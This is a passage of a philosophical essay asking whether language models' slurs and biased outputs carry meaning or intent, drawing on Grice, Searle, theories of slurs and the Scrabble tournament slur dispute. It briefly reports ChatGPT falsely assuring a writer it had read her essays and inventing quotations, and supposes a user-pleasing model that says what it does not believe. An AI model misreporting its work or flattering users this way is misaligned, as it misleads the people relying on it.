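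*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested six recent models with 1,200 prompts. Associations between Muslims and violence were 12 to 34 percent stronger when the models wrote out their reasoning than when they completed the text directly. When the models made simulated decisions about matters such as loans, job applications and content moderation, outcomes for Muslims and others differed by 9 to 22 percentage points on identical evidence. The bias grew by 18 to 27 percent when the prompt included news of recent conflicts. *MIRAGE* is a conference workshop paper, and its exact figures need independent confirmation before they can be relied on. Together with the earlier studies, it suggests that further training changed which prompts bring out the association but did not remove it.

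### The rigged bag

If premise 3 of the Scrabble argument means that a model's output comes about by chance, these results refute it. A defender can accept that and revise the analogy. If someone fills a bag with tiles that carry whole words, including hundreds of copies of one slur, the slur will come out repeatedly and not by accident, even though the bag has no intentions.

An opponent could object that even this bag doesn't respond to a prompt. The defender can then imagine a room with one bag for each word of English. Each bag contains the words that follow its label in a pile of old newspapers, with one copy for each occurrence. A simple machine takes the last word of the prompt, draws a word from the bag with that label, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the new word. The resulting text would roughly resemble the last line of Shannon's series. If the newspapers often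 printed "attacked" after "Muslims" but rarely after "Buddhists", the room's output would show the same pattern. It would depend on the prompt and reproduce a stereotype, but nobody would attribute malice to the bags.

A system can be far from random and respond to a prompt without intending anything. This is the defender's best reply, and it means the GPT-3 figures can't establish intent on their own, however large the gap between groups.

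But a defender who gives this reply can no longer say that the output reveals nothing about the model. We know what is in an ordinary Scrabble set, so we learn nothing new about it when tiles dropped on the floor spell a slur. If somebody rigged the bag, a run of slurs is good evidence of what they put inside. In the same way, GPT-3's 66 violent continuations out of 100 are evidence of the probabilities it assigned after the word "Muslims". The defender can still deny that those probabilities amount to an attitude.

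The room of bags also does much less than a modern model, so an opponent may doubt that a conclusion about one applies to the other. The room would stop at "dwushed", for example, because it has no bag for that word. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas raise a similar objection to people who compare models with Wikipedia or a card catalogue, neither of which can diagnose a patient or translate a text. They regard pattern matching as an ingredient of real intelligence, not an alternative to it. But their argument is about intelligence, and a system could be much more intelligent than the room of bags without wanting to insult anyone. The rigged bag comparison doesn't settle whether anything in the computation behind a model's probabilities amounts to an aim.

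## Whether words can mean something and offend when no one means them

Birhane called GPT-3's essay on Ethiopia false and racist, and her complaint seems to make sense even if nothing in GPT-3 aimed to insult anyone. But an essay can be false only if its sentences mean something, and according to an influential tradition in the philosophy of language, what a sentence means depends on what somebody intended by it. If that tradition is right and models have no such intentions, a slur in a model's output is not a word, and the essay made no claims about Ethiopia.

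### Grice's account and the puzzle it creates

The tradition goes back to the British philosopher Paul Grice, who explained speaker meaning in terms of intentions in his article "Meaning" (1957). A host who wants his guests to go home might fake a yawn and hope they think it is real, a plan that depends on their not noticing the yawn is fake. Or he might yawn loudly while looking at the clock, so that they see he wants them to leave and leave for that reason. On Grice's account, the host means something only by the loud yawn, because only then does he have a communicative intention, which is an intention to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that intention.

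Insults work like a deliberately loud yawn. A man who calls his neighbour vermin wants the neighbour to feel despised, and to feel it because he recognises the intention. If the man secretly scratches the neighbour's car, he may upset him just as much, but he hasn't communicated anything to him.

Grice distinguished the kind of meaning that language has from the kind in "smoke means fire", which requires no intentions. People disagree about whether models' sentences have the first kind.

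According to Stone and Stojnić's *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), Grice hoped to explain word meaning through speaker meaning, and later philosophers gave intentions a larger role. "He noticed a weird racket in the closet" may contain the word for a loud noise or the word for a piece of sports equipment, which has a different origin. According to David Kaplan, the speaker's intention determines which word it is. Saul Kripke held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same person as those they got it from. On these views, without the right intentions, there would be no fact about which words somebody has produced, or whether they have produced any.

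Stone and Stojnić state the resulting puzzle as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

They give several grounds for denying that chatbots have such intentions. Post-training rewards a model for texts that human raters would prefer, but the reward need not be higher for texts that convey any particular claim. It might be higher for certain words, whatever they mean. The ratings also come from people other than the user, so a high score doesn't depend on what the user comes to think, let alone on the user recognising an intention.

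The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever avoid the puzzle by attributing a full mental life to ChatGPT. Most others who respond to it reconsider what language requires.

### Meaning as the reader's illusion

The best-known response is that chatbot text has no meaning. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, in the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", wrote that when only one side of an exchange means anything, what the other side seems to understand is "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language", as Stone and Stojnić quote them. On this view, a reader who finds a cliché about Ethiopia in GPT-3's essay would have put it there himself. Someone who holds this view can still object to the essay, but only on the grounds that GPT-3 produces strings that readers can't help taking as racist.

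Stone and Stojnić think this makes ordinary criticism needlessly roundabout. Their main example is a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She had asked for help choosing among her essays, and when she grew suspicious, ChatGPT assured her that it was reading "every word". It then quoted lines she had never written. We can call that assurance false only if its words meant something.

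They also argue that the illusion of meaning would extend to what people write. Suppose a doctor wants to remind his child of a school test but accidentally sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. The nurse can say that she followed the message, and it would be bizarre to reply that the message had no meaning. The example is weaker than it looks because the doctor did mean something by the sentence. A defender of Bender and colleagues could say that the words got their meaning from what he wanted to tell his child. A better counterexample would be a word that nobody intended to produce.

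### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that people need much less to refer to something than we tend to think. Luke, who texted that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, may have read only one sentence about Peano in his life, and it was false, so his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. He still refers to Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it leads back to Peano. They also use Putnam's example of someone who can't tell elms from beeches. If he points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he has said something false, because his word "beech" means what it means to tree experts.

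GPT-3 never saw Ethiopia and may have had no beliefs about it. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, "Ethiopia" in its essay can still refer to the country, because the word came from texts by people whose use of it traces back to the place.

They don't claim to have settled the matter, which they think depends on whether a model belongs to our community of speakers. They see models' ordinary way of conversing as a point in favour of including them. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is text on a screen. If he learned to send sensible messages, most of us would accept him as a fellow speaker. But when Izzy writes "Get me out of here!", we assume he wants to get out, and that may be why we accept him so readily.

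Mandelkern and Linzen reject the idea that a speaker must intend to refer to whatever fits his beliefs, since Luke would then have referred to Gödel. They take more seriously the idea that he must intend, if only implicitly, to use the word as his community does. Small children manage this without being able to explain it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do, so their argument weakens the required intention but doesn't eliminate it.

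Reference is also only part of what a slur means. A slur for Ethiopians and the word "Ethiopians" refer to the same people, so something other than reference must make the slur worse.

### Copying words and inventing them

A photocopy can be meaningful even if nobody meant to make it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a page of a Shakespeare biography that falls out of its binding and into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative meaning because it comes from the intentions of the biography's writer. The meaning of a language model's output is harder to explain this way, since many of its sentences are new.

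Lederman and Mahowald work up to modern models from simple statistical ones, much like those behind Shannon's series:

| How the program chooses | Are its words meaningful? | Are its sentences meaningful? |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, by frequency | No | No |
| Whole words, by frequency | Yes, as copies | No, even if one happens to read well |
| Words, given the one or two before | Yes | Short phrases perhaps, long sentences probably not |
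| Words, given the previous thousand or so | Yes | Yes, because it reproduces whole passages |
| Words, as a modern language model does | Yes | Yes, if it picks up what makes its training text intelligible |

Ordinary Scrabble tiles are like the letter program, so tiles that spell a slur don't form a word. The rigged bag, whose tiles carry whole words, is like the program that chooses words by frequency. A slur drawn from it would be a real slur, just as a photocopy of one would be. But three tiles that read "I hate them" would not make a sentence, because the words would have been combined by chance, without what Lederman and Mahowald call the "glue" that holds a sentence together.

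Grammar alone isn't enough to make a string of words meaningful. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility instead. Their rough test is that a program should produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and gibberish when trained on gibberish. Modern models clearly meet the first condition. Lederman and Mahowald didn't test the second, but they find it extremely plausible that models would meet it too.

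A sentence can be false and still make sense. "Shakespeare was born in 2023" does, and so does a racist falsehood about Ethiopia, which would get its meaning from the people whose texts supplied its words and patterns.

Copying can't so easily explain words that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though probably nobody in the training text had called him that. Lederman and Mahowald also propose a test in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. They expected models to succeed but had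 not established how reliably models do so.

The same difficulty would arise if a model invented an insulting name for a group at a user's request, because the name would have no history of contemptuous use.

Lederman and Mahowald look for human intentions that could give an invented name its meaning, and find an objection to each candidate:

- The people who rate answers during post-training might supply it, but models without that training can probably do the task as well.
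- The developers might, but two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful names.
- The user might, but another program could have generated the prompt by chance.
- The reader might, and they find this the most promising idea. But a reader can interpret marks left by the wind just as easily.

They suggest a simpler explanation, that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This would be evidence of real intentions on theories that attribute a mental state to anything whose behaviour that state explains well. An invented slur would then also be evidence, but only that the model intended to use a certain word for a certain group. It wouldn't show that the model wanted to insult the group, particularly if a user had asked for the word.

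### Producing a word without intending it

Stone and Stojnić reject the requirement of communicative intentions for both people and chatbots. They rely on psychologists' models of speech, in which each concept in the message a speaker has in mind activates an entry in the speaker's lexicon, a mental store of words. The activation spreads to related entries, so the concept of a dog activates "dog" but also "cat" and "bone". The speaker then produces the most active word, which is sometimes the wrong one. For example, a person who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". He did not intend to say "rats", but what he said is still false and would lose him the point in a quiz.

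The speaker intended to say "cats" but said "rats", a word nobody intended, whereas someone did intend the words of the doctor's message. The slip suggests that a speaker can produce a word without intending to, and that intending a word is not enough to produce it. According to Stone and Stojnić, the sound counts as the word "rats" because the process behind it selected the entry for "rats" from a learned lexicon, and that entry traces back through other speakers to whoever coined the word. No such selection occurs when a wave leaves letter shapes on a beach.

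During pretraining, the numbers a language model uses to represent "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" move away from those it uses near "din" and "awful", because separating the two senses improves prediction. Stone and Stojnić cite studies of trained models as strong evidence that they distinguish fine-grained senses of words in this way. They conclude that models produce words, and that these words have their usual meanings. They compare this to a chess program, whose outputs we count as moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules of chess.

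A follower of Grice could answer that the quiz contestant was still trying to tell people something. His slip shows that one word can lack an intention of its own, but it doesn't show that something with no intentions could speak. The chess program is more relevant, since nobody thinks it has to intend its moves. But engineers built it to play chess, so their intentions may make its moves count as moves. Stone and Stojnić themselves stress that engineers don't design the form and content of a chatbot's sentences in that way.

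Stone and Stojnić's account also has to cover words whose reference changes with the context. We can't tell exactly what "They are vermin" means until we know who "they" are, which is traditionally thought to depend on the speaker's intention. Stone and Stojnić think it depends on linguistic rules, and give an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People who hear this think the speaker has mistakenly called Reagan "her". If we interpreted pronouns by working out what the speaker intended, we could easily take "her" to be Thatcher, and the sentence would sound fine. So if a user asks a model about Ethiopians and it answers "They are vermin", the answer would normally be about Ethiopians, even if the model intended nothing.

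Stone and Stojnić imagine a human friend playing the same game as GPT-4. He wants to describe Paul Barras, a politician of the French Revolution, but misremembers the facts and gives a description that fits another, Robespierre. They hold that the name he invents, "Marion Starlight", still refers to Robespierre, because a new name gets its reference from the circumstances in which someone introduces it and from the text around it. GPT-4 could therefore name Robespierre without intending to.

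This would block the inference from new names to intentions, but the judgement about the friend is open to doubt. We could just as well say that the friend named Barras and was wrong about Barras's life, as Luke was wrong about Peano. It is less clear what could override the friend's intention, because "Marion Starlight" has no history like the one that ties "Peano" to Peano whatever Luke believes.

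Lederman and Mahowald would agree with Stone and Stojnić that when a model produces a familiar slur, it is a real slur, and that Scrabble tiles on the floor can only look like one. This difference is little evidence of intent, because Stone and Stojnić would find the same meaning in the output of a mindless program that stitches together passages from other texts.

### Where a slur's offensiveness lies

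Philosophers disagree about what makes slurs offensive, and their theories have different consequences for machines. Some, such as Christopher Hom, place the offensiveness in the word's meaning. On this view, a slur for a group means something like "member of that group and contemptible for it", whoever or whatever produces it, so a model's slur is as insulting in meaning as a person's. If fallen Scrabble tiles haven't formed a word, they have no such meaning, and the guest who winces at them is reacting to a resemblance.

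Slurs are a difficulty for this theory because they offend even when the speaker denies the insulting description. For example, "He is not a [slur]" is still insulting. DiFranco and Morgan note in *No Harm, Still Foul* that a slur can offend even inside quotation marks.

Other philosophers, including Robin Jeshion and Elisabeth Camp, hold that people who use a slur signal a derogatory attitude such as contempt. That would explain why adding "not" doesn't remove the offence. What this implies for a model depends on what we mean by expressing an attitude. DiFranco and Morgan use a distinction from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars between three ways of expressing something. A sentence can express a thought by convention. Behaviour can express the state that caused it, as a wince expresses pain. And a person can express a state by intentionally doing something.

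If a slur expresses contempt by convention, a slur from a model does so too. It expresses contempt the way a wince expresses pain only if contempt caused it. It is an act of expressing contempt only if the model acted intentionally. The Scrabble tiles don't express contempt in any of these ways. Two people who argue about whether a chatbot "expressed hatred" may agree about the chatbot but use the word "expressed" differently.

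Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore take a third position, that slurs offend because using them breaks a prohibition, whatever the words mean. This explains well why even quoting a slur can cause trouble. DiFranco and Morgan describe how Laurie Sheck, who taught creative writing at The New School, quoted the writer James Baldwin's use of the N-word in class. A student complained, and the university investigated Sheck before clearing her.

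A model can't defy a prohibition unless it can follow one. But the forbidden word still appears on the reader's screen, and someone who could have prevented that may have broken the prohibition. Even Scrabble tiles can cause offence on this theory. Tiles that fall and happen to spell the word break no rule, but a host who notices it and leaves it on the floor all evening probably does.

### Wrong without harm, and harm without an insulter

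Many discussions of slurs focus on their effects. DiFranco and Morgan think this leaves something out, and describe two cases to show it. In one, two extreme bigots use a slur in a conversation nobody else can hear. In the other, a bigot uses it when he is alone, or only in his head. They stipulate that nobody is hurt and nobody becomes more prejudiced, because these people are already as prejudiced as they can be. Using the slur still seems wrong in both cases.

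They explain this with what they call the inheritance principle. If a derogatory attitude is morally defective, expressing it through an intentional action is wrong, although other considerations may outweigh the wrong. Expressing an attitude here means manifesting and endorsing it, which people can do without having it. A man who uses slurs to fit in with racist friends endorses a contempt he doesn't feel. So does an undercover agent who uses slurs to avoid detection in a white supremacist organisation, but his purpose justifies using them.

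If we apply the principle to a model, it is excused by a lack of intentional action but not by a lack of contempt. DiFranco and Morgan say that a Freudian slip appears unobjectionable, and the same would go for fallen tiles. But they think well-meaning people can slur unintentionally. An academic might keep repeating a slur as an example in front of people it targets, who could reasonably take this as disrespect. The academic doesn't want to disparage anyone, but does choose to say the word. So the intention that matters may be no more than choosing to say the word, and a model might do that without ill will.

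DiFranco and Morgan decide whether someone has slurred a group by asking whether a member of the group could reasonably interpret the act as disparaging them for belonging to it. They don't want targets to have to prove what the speaker felt or that the remark did damage. An Ethiopian reader could reasonably interpret GPT-3's essay that way. But the test is for acts, so anyone who uses it to show that GPT-3 slurred Ethiopians is assuming that the essay was an act.

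Aytekin's two-part essay *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* (2025) considers the opposite case, in which there is harm but nobody has insulted anyone. Aytekin holds that a model can produce insulting language but can't insult anyone, because it lacks intent, consciousness and an understanding of the words. Aytekin still thinks people are right to be offended, for three reasons.

One reason Aytekin gives for distinguishing a model's slur from one spelled by fallen Scrabble tiles is that slurs hurt and humiliate people whatever their source. But this applies to the tiles too, since a slur on the floor might also upset someone who had been abused with that word. A better reason is that a model's slur, unlike one in fallen tiles, reflects prejudice in its training text and a failure of oversight by the people who built it, so anger at the slur can be anger at something real. Aytekin's remaining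 reason is that people can use models to mass-produce personal abuse. In that case, the person who wrote the prompt is the insulter.

Aytekin also mentions that a Turkish court blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after it generated insulting content about Turkey's president. Blocking a chatbot keeps more such text from reaching people, whether or not the chatbot can insult anyone.

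### Slurs on a real Scrabble board

In an actual game of Scrabble, a player chooses each word. Players have argued about slurs since 1993, when Judith Grad, a Virginia gallery owner, learned that the official Scrabble dictionary allowed them. According to Smithsonian magazine, the entry that prompted her campaign was "jew" as an offensive verb meaning to bargain. The campaign led Hasbro, which owns the game in North America, to announce that it would remove the offensive words. Players protested that words on a Scrabble board have no meaning beyond the value of their letters. The slurs were removed from the dictionary sold to the public, but tournament players kept a separate list that included them.

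The dispute began again in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. NASPA's *Slurs*, a page by the North American tournament players' association, records that a player, Jim Hughes, asked it to remove the N-word. Two days later, NASPA's chief executive, John Chew, asked the advisory board to vote on removing all the offensive terms. Waldstein (2020), in *Scrabble Tournaments Move Toward Banning Racial and Ethnic Slurs*, counted 226 of them.

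Chew said that members were split about evenly. Reports conflict on what the advisory board decided. Neuman (2020) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the board voted to remove 236 words. According to Associations Now's *Scrabble Players Group Removes Racial, Ethnic Slurs From Tournament Word List* (2020), the board voted against Chew's proposal, and the executive committee went ahead anyway.

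In 2021, Mattel, which owns Scrabble outside North America, removed 400 derogatory terms from its word lists, LADbible reported, citing The Times. Three prominent members of the world players' association quit in protest. One of them, Darryl Francis, who had overseen word lists since the 1980s, argued that listed words "only become slurs when used with a derogatory purpose or intent".

Noel Livermore, a Black player from Florida, opposed removing any words in 2020. He told Waldstein that he needed to score points and said of the words, "on that board, they don't have any meaning". Josephine Flowers, a Black player from Arkansas, wanted the slurs removed. She described looking at a slur for a whole 45-minute game and wondering whether her opponent had played it as a slight or because it was the first word that came to mind.

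Flowers's question is about the difference between intending to play a word and intending to insult someone. A Scrabble player who plays a slur normally isn't saying anything with it, so there is no speaker meaning in Grice's sense and he insults nobody. But he could choose the slur over an equally good word because of who his opponent is, and the board would look the same.

Livermore is right if he means that players don't say anything with the words they play, but the words themselves seem to keep their meaning. Since the rules exclude proper names, "jew" counts on the board only as the offensive verb, even if the player is thinking only of the score. This counts against Kaplan's claim that the speaker's intention determines which word he has produced. Livermore also recalled that he once played an obscenity against a woman and apologised to her, which he would have had no reason to do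 if the word were only a way to score.

Flowers told Waldstein that she had regularly played one three-letter slur without understanding what it meant, so she could not have intended to insult anyone with it. By Francis's standard, the word was not a slur when she played it. NASPA defines a slur as "a word that is used to degrade what it describes", so by its standard the word was a slur even though she played it innocently. The two standards need not conflict, because Francis may be describing what people do with words, while NASPA is classifying the words themselves.

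Each theory of slurs can explain part of the dispute. If the offence is in the content, the word keeps that content on the board even though nobody is asserting anything. If it is in the attitude, that explains why Flowers wondered about her opponent's attitude. If slurs are prohibited words, the tournament list exempted players without the agreement of the rest of society. John McWhorter, a linguist at Columbia University, proposed playing asterisk tiles in place of the offensive words. This would spare people from seeing a slur, but the opponent would still know that someone had played one.

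Scrabble players' excuse that they pick words for a score doesn't apply to GPT-3, though a defender could point out that training also rewards a model for its choice of words. Stone and Stojnić allow that this reward might have nothing to do with what the words mean. But a Scrabble player is innocent because the meaning of the word made no difference to his choice. He would have played the same letters if they had spelled a word for a teapot. GPT-3 wrote about violence far more often when the prompt mentioned Muslims than when it mentioned other groups, so its output was affected by what the words were about, or at least by which words they appear with in the training text.

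## What intentions and attitudes are, and whether a model could have them

An actor who plays a bigot says a slur because of what it means, since the scene calls for an insult, yet the actor insults nobody. If a model's output also depends on what its words mean, the Scrabble player's excuse does not apply to the model, but the actor's might.

### Speakers who do not mean it

Other people besides actors produce offensive words without a matching attitude. A teacher may say a slur while reading an old novel aloud to a class. A sleep-talker may curse someone who exists only in a dream. Tourette's syndrome is a neurological condition that causes involuntary movements and sounds called tics, and for a minority of people who have it, the tics include shouting obscenities or slurs. What they shout can fit the situation closely, because it may be the word they are most anxious not to say.

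The table compares these speakers with a man who insults his neighbour.

| Speaker | Knows what the word means | Chooses to say it | Aims to insult someone present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher reading aloud | Usually | Yes | No |
| Sleep-talker | When awake | No | No |
| Person with a vocal tic | Yes | No | No |
| Man insulting his neighbour | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column shows what intent adds. The man chooses his words for their effect on the neighbour and would change them if they failed. He would shout if the neighbour didn't hear, and might make a rude gesture if the neighbour didn't speak his language. The actor would stick to the script even if nobody in the audience understood the language.

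All five people have minds, and any of them could despise the group the slur names. But the actor would say the line whether or not he despised that group, so the line isn't evidence of his attitude either way. Even if someone proved that language models have minds, we would still have to ask whether a particular racist sentence came from an attitude or from something more like a script.

Intent can also occur without ill will. A heckler who takes money to abuse a visiting team intends to insult the players but may have nothing against them. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a scheme from the philosopher Michael Bratman that separates desires from intentions. An agent has beliefs about the state of the world and desires that rank its possible future states, and it forms intentions about how to act to reach a state it prefers. The heckler desires money and intends to get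 it by insulting the players.

### Four accounts of an attitude

According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), philosophers commonly define agency as the capacity for intentional action, meaning action caused by the agent's beliefs and intentions. That definition helps only if we know what beliefs and intentions are, and philosophers disagree about this.

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that to believe or want something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. A man's desire to humiliate his neighbour would be a brain state that represents the neighbour's humiliation and, together with his beliefs about which words hurt, makes him say them. On this view, a model that intends an insult would need an internal state that represents someone being insulted and steers its choice of words towards that result. A model that reliably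 refuses to write insults must also represent them in some way, so representing them is not enough for intent.

There is good evidence that models represent things. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. A separate program could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, that when other researchers altered the internal record of a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. But representing the board is different from wanting to win, and Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that the model searches through future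 moves for a way to win.

Some systems built around a language model come closer to having aims in this sense. They record what they have observed and what they want in text files, which they use to choose what to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such systems have beliefs and desires by Fodor's standard, since "their language of thought is English!" If a file contained the sentence "I want this customer to feel stupid", and the system chose its replies accordingly, a representationalist might have to accept that it intended to insult the customer, even if a prankster had typed the sentence into the file. Philosophers who use human psychology to define the causal role an intention must play could still deny this, because such systems differ so much from people internally.

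Dispositionalists think an attitude is a stable pattern in what someone would do in various circumstances. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A model that intended an insult would therefore be disposed to produce whatever text would insult the target. If a filter blocked a slur, the model would misspell it or turn to sarcasm. GPT-3's tendency to continue sentences about Muslims with descriptions of violence was also a disposition, but a tendency to produce certain kinds of text is much narrower than a disposition to insult someone by whatever means are available.

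Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that someone has an attitude if it is part of the best explanation of their behaviour as rational, whatever goes on inside them. They attribute beliefs and desires together, since a man who shouts "vermin" is trying to insult his neighbour only if he believes the neighbour will understand. On this view, a model intends an insult only if the aim of insulting someone explains its output better than the alternatives do. Often it is enough to say that the model continued a hostile text in the same tone, or wrote what the user asked for.

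Finally, some philosophers hold that an attitude must be conscious or at least able to become conscious. On this view, a sleeping man still resents his neighbour because he would be aware of the resentment if he woke up and thought about it. A model, on the same view, could not intend anything, including an insult, unless it were capable of conscious experience. A survey of American adults cited by Millière and Buckner found that 67 percent attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, so readers who see hatred in a chatbot's words may be assuming that the chatbot is capable of such experience.

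Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some think consciousness depends on the workings of a living body. Others think models lack particular features that engineers could add, such as feedback loops or a shared workspace through which the parts of a mind exchange information. If attitudes require consciousness and the consensus is right, current models have no attitudes. This is the strong conclusion people draw from the Scrabble tiles, but the support for it would come from a theory of consciousness rather than from the tiles.

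The requirement that attitudes be conscious is hard to reconcile with how we ordinarily talk about prejudice. A manager may treat Ethiopian applicants worse for years and sincerely deny disliking them, and many people would say he has an attitude he is unaware of. A defender of the requirement can answer that the manager could become aware of his attitude, whereas a model could not. But then consciousness played no part in producing his conduct, so it is unclear why a similar state in a model should not count as an attitude.

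### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle's 1980 article "Minds, Brains, and Programs" gives the best-known argument against machines having intentions of their own. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him Chinese characters on slips of paper, and the book tells him which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that people outside think a native speaker is answering, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer following the same rules has nothing he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding, or for any other mental state that is about something.

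Suppose the rules lead Searle to pass out a Chinese slur for Ethiopians. The slur may well offend whoever reads it, and unlike the arrangement of fallen tiles, it depends on the question he was given. But Searle can't have intended the insult, since the characters are only shapes to him. His room supports the denial of intent much better than Scrabble tiles do. It is also a better example than the room full of bags of words, because it could in principle produce any text that a language model produces.

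The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system. The room as a whole might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person understands English although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can insist that his head would contain a second set of attitudes, to which he has no access. That is hard to believe, but an interpretationist has a reason to accept it, since giving sensible answers to every question is the kind of conduct that attitudes explain. So the thought experiment mainly persuades people who already think that having attitudes depends on something besides conduct.

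Searle accepted that machines could have intentions. He regarded brains as machines, and thought that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would have a mind too. But he denied that computation alone supplies those powers. He also thought that we attribute mental states to ordinary artefacts by metaphor. Stone and Stojnić apply that remark to phrases such as "a search found", which nobody takes to mean that the search was looking for anything. For Searle, "the chatbot insulted me" would also be a metaphor, unless it meant only that the words were insulting.

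### From answering a question to having an aim

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and plans. They begin with the everyday observation that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris.

Cappelen and Dever then argue step by step from that observation to goals. Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions. Anything that performs actions has intentions that set the goal of those actions, and anything that has intentions has the goal of realising them. They think it is reasonable to infer an intention from an action, and that only strong evidence to the contrary should make you withdraw the inference. They don't insist that these links hold by definition.

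They also criticise the reasoning behind denials such as that of Gaumond and Wittes, who called ChatGPT lines of code. They point out that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but still has value. Millière and Buckner criticise a related inference, which they call the redescription fallacy. People reason that since training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does.

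A critic could add the premise that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever answer with a dilemma. If "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the critic has admitted that the model does both. If it doesn't, the critic has assumed from the start that the model can't do them. The dilemma leaves out a third option, in which the critic describes the behaviour neutrally, as the appearance of suitable words on a screen, and argues that text prediction explains that. This would leave open whether the words amount to an answer, and neither side would have assumed its conclusion.

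This is also the weak point of Cappelen and Dever's first step. Searle would say that his room produced suitable characters although no one in it understood the question. Cappelen and Dever reply to such doubts that we discover other people's mental lives without examining their brains or settling on a theory of mind, and they see no reason to demand more of a model. One reason might be that other people are built like us and learned to talk as we did, which gives us evidence beyond what they say.

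Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't settle whether a model intends to insult anyone. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT why rents are rising, and it replies with a racist falsehood about immigrants. By Cappelen and Dever's reasoning, it intended to answer the question. Whether it also intended to insult immigrants is a separate question, as it would be for a taxi driver who said the same thing because he had read it somewhere and believed it. If they are right, we can't excuse the remark on the grounds that a model can't mean anything. We would have to ask what the remark was for, as we would if a person had made it.

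They also don't answer someone who thinks that intentions require consciousness. They leave consciousness out of their book, partly because they find the subject too hard and partly because they doubt that the word refers to a single thing.

### How stable an aim has to be

Unlike Cappelen and Dever, Goldstein and Levinstein start from existing theories of mind and check how far models satisfy them. They conclude that models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether models have robust dispositions to act.

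Some of the evidence for attributing intentions and attitudes to language models comes from bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. One study found that an older version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the role of the player receiving them. Newer evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models with access to files, editors and other tools. They break a large task into smaller ones, write the code, run tests and try something else when a test fails. Many also write a plan before they start and follow it. To an interpretationist, it seems natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification and intends to carry out its plan.

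Goldstein and Levinstein point out, however, that the agent's goals come from a user's instructions and that each session starts without memory of earlier ones. These are better reasons to doubt that a model has lasting desires than to doubt that it has intent. The heckler got his goal from whoever paid him, but he still intended to insult the players. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia can intend an insult even if he will forget it by the evening.

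Patrick Butlin made a similar distinction in a 2025 paper that Millière and Buckner summarise. He counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help achieve a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Many agents built on language models arguably meet the first standard, but most get their goals from their designers and so don't meet the second. If Butlin is right, a model that a user had instructed to harass someone might pursue that goal competently without wanting anything.

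Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. When a model's behaviour depends so heavily on how a prompt is worded, it is hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal by various means. One of the two replies they suggest is that each session produces a separate agent. If you ask for poetry on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent would want to beat you at chess and have no interest in poetry.

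The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, even though its output changes, and that it doesn't always say what it believes. Such a model might write slurs for a user who enjoys them and condemn slurs for a user who doesn't. It would pursue the same goal each time without holding a steady view of the people the slurs are about, rather like a man who uses slurs to fit in with racist friends. If models work this way, we can learn as little about their attitudes from their polite remarks as from their offensive ones.

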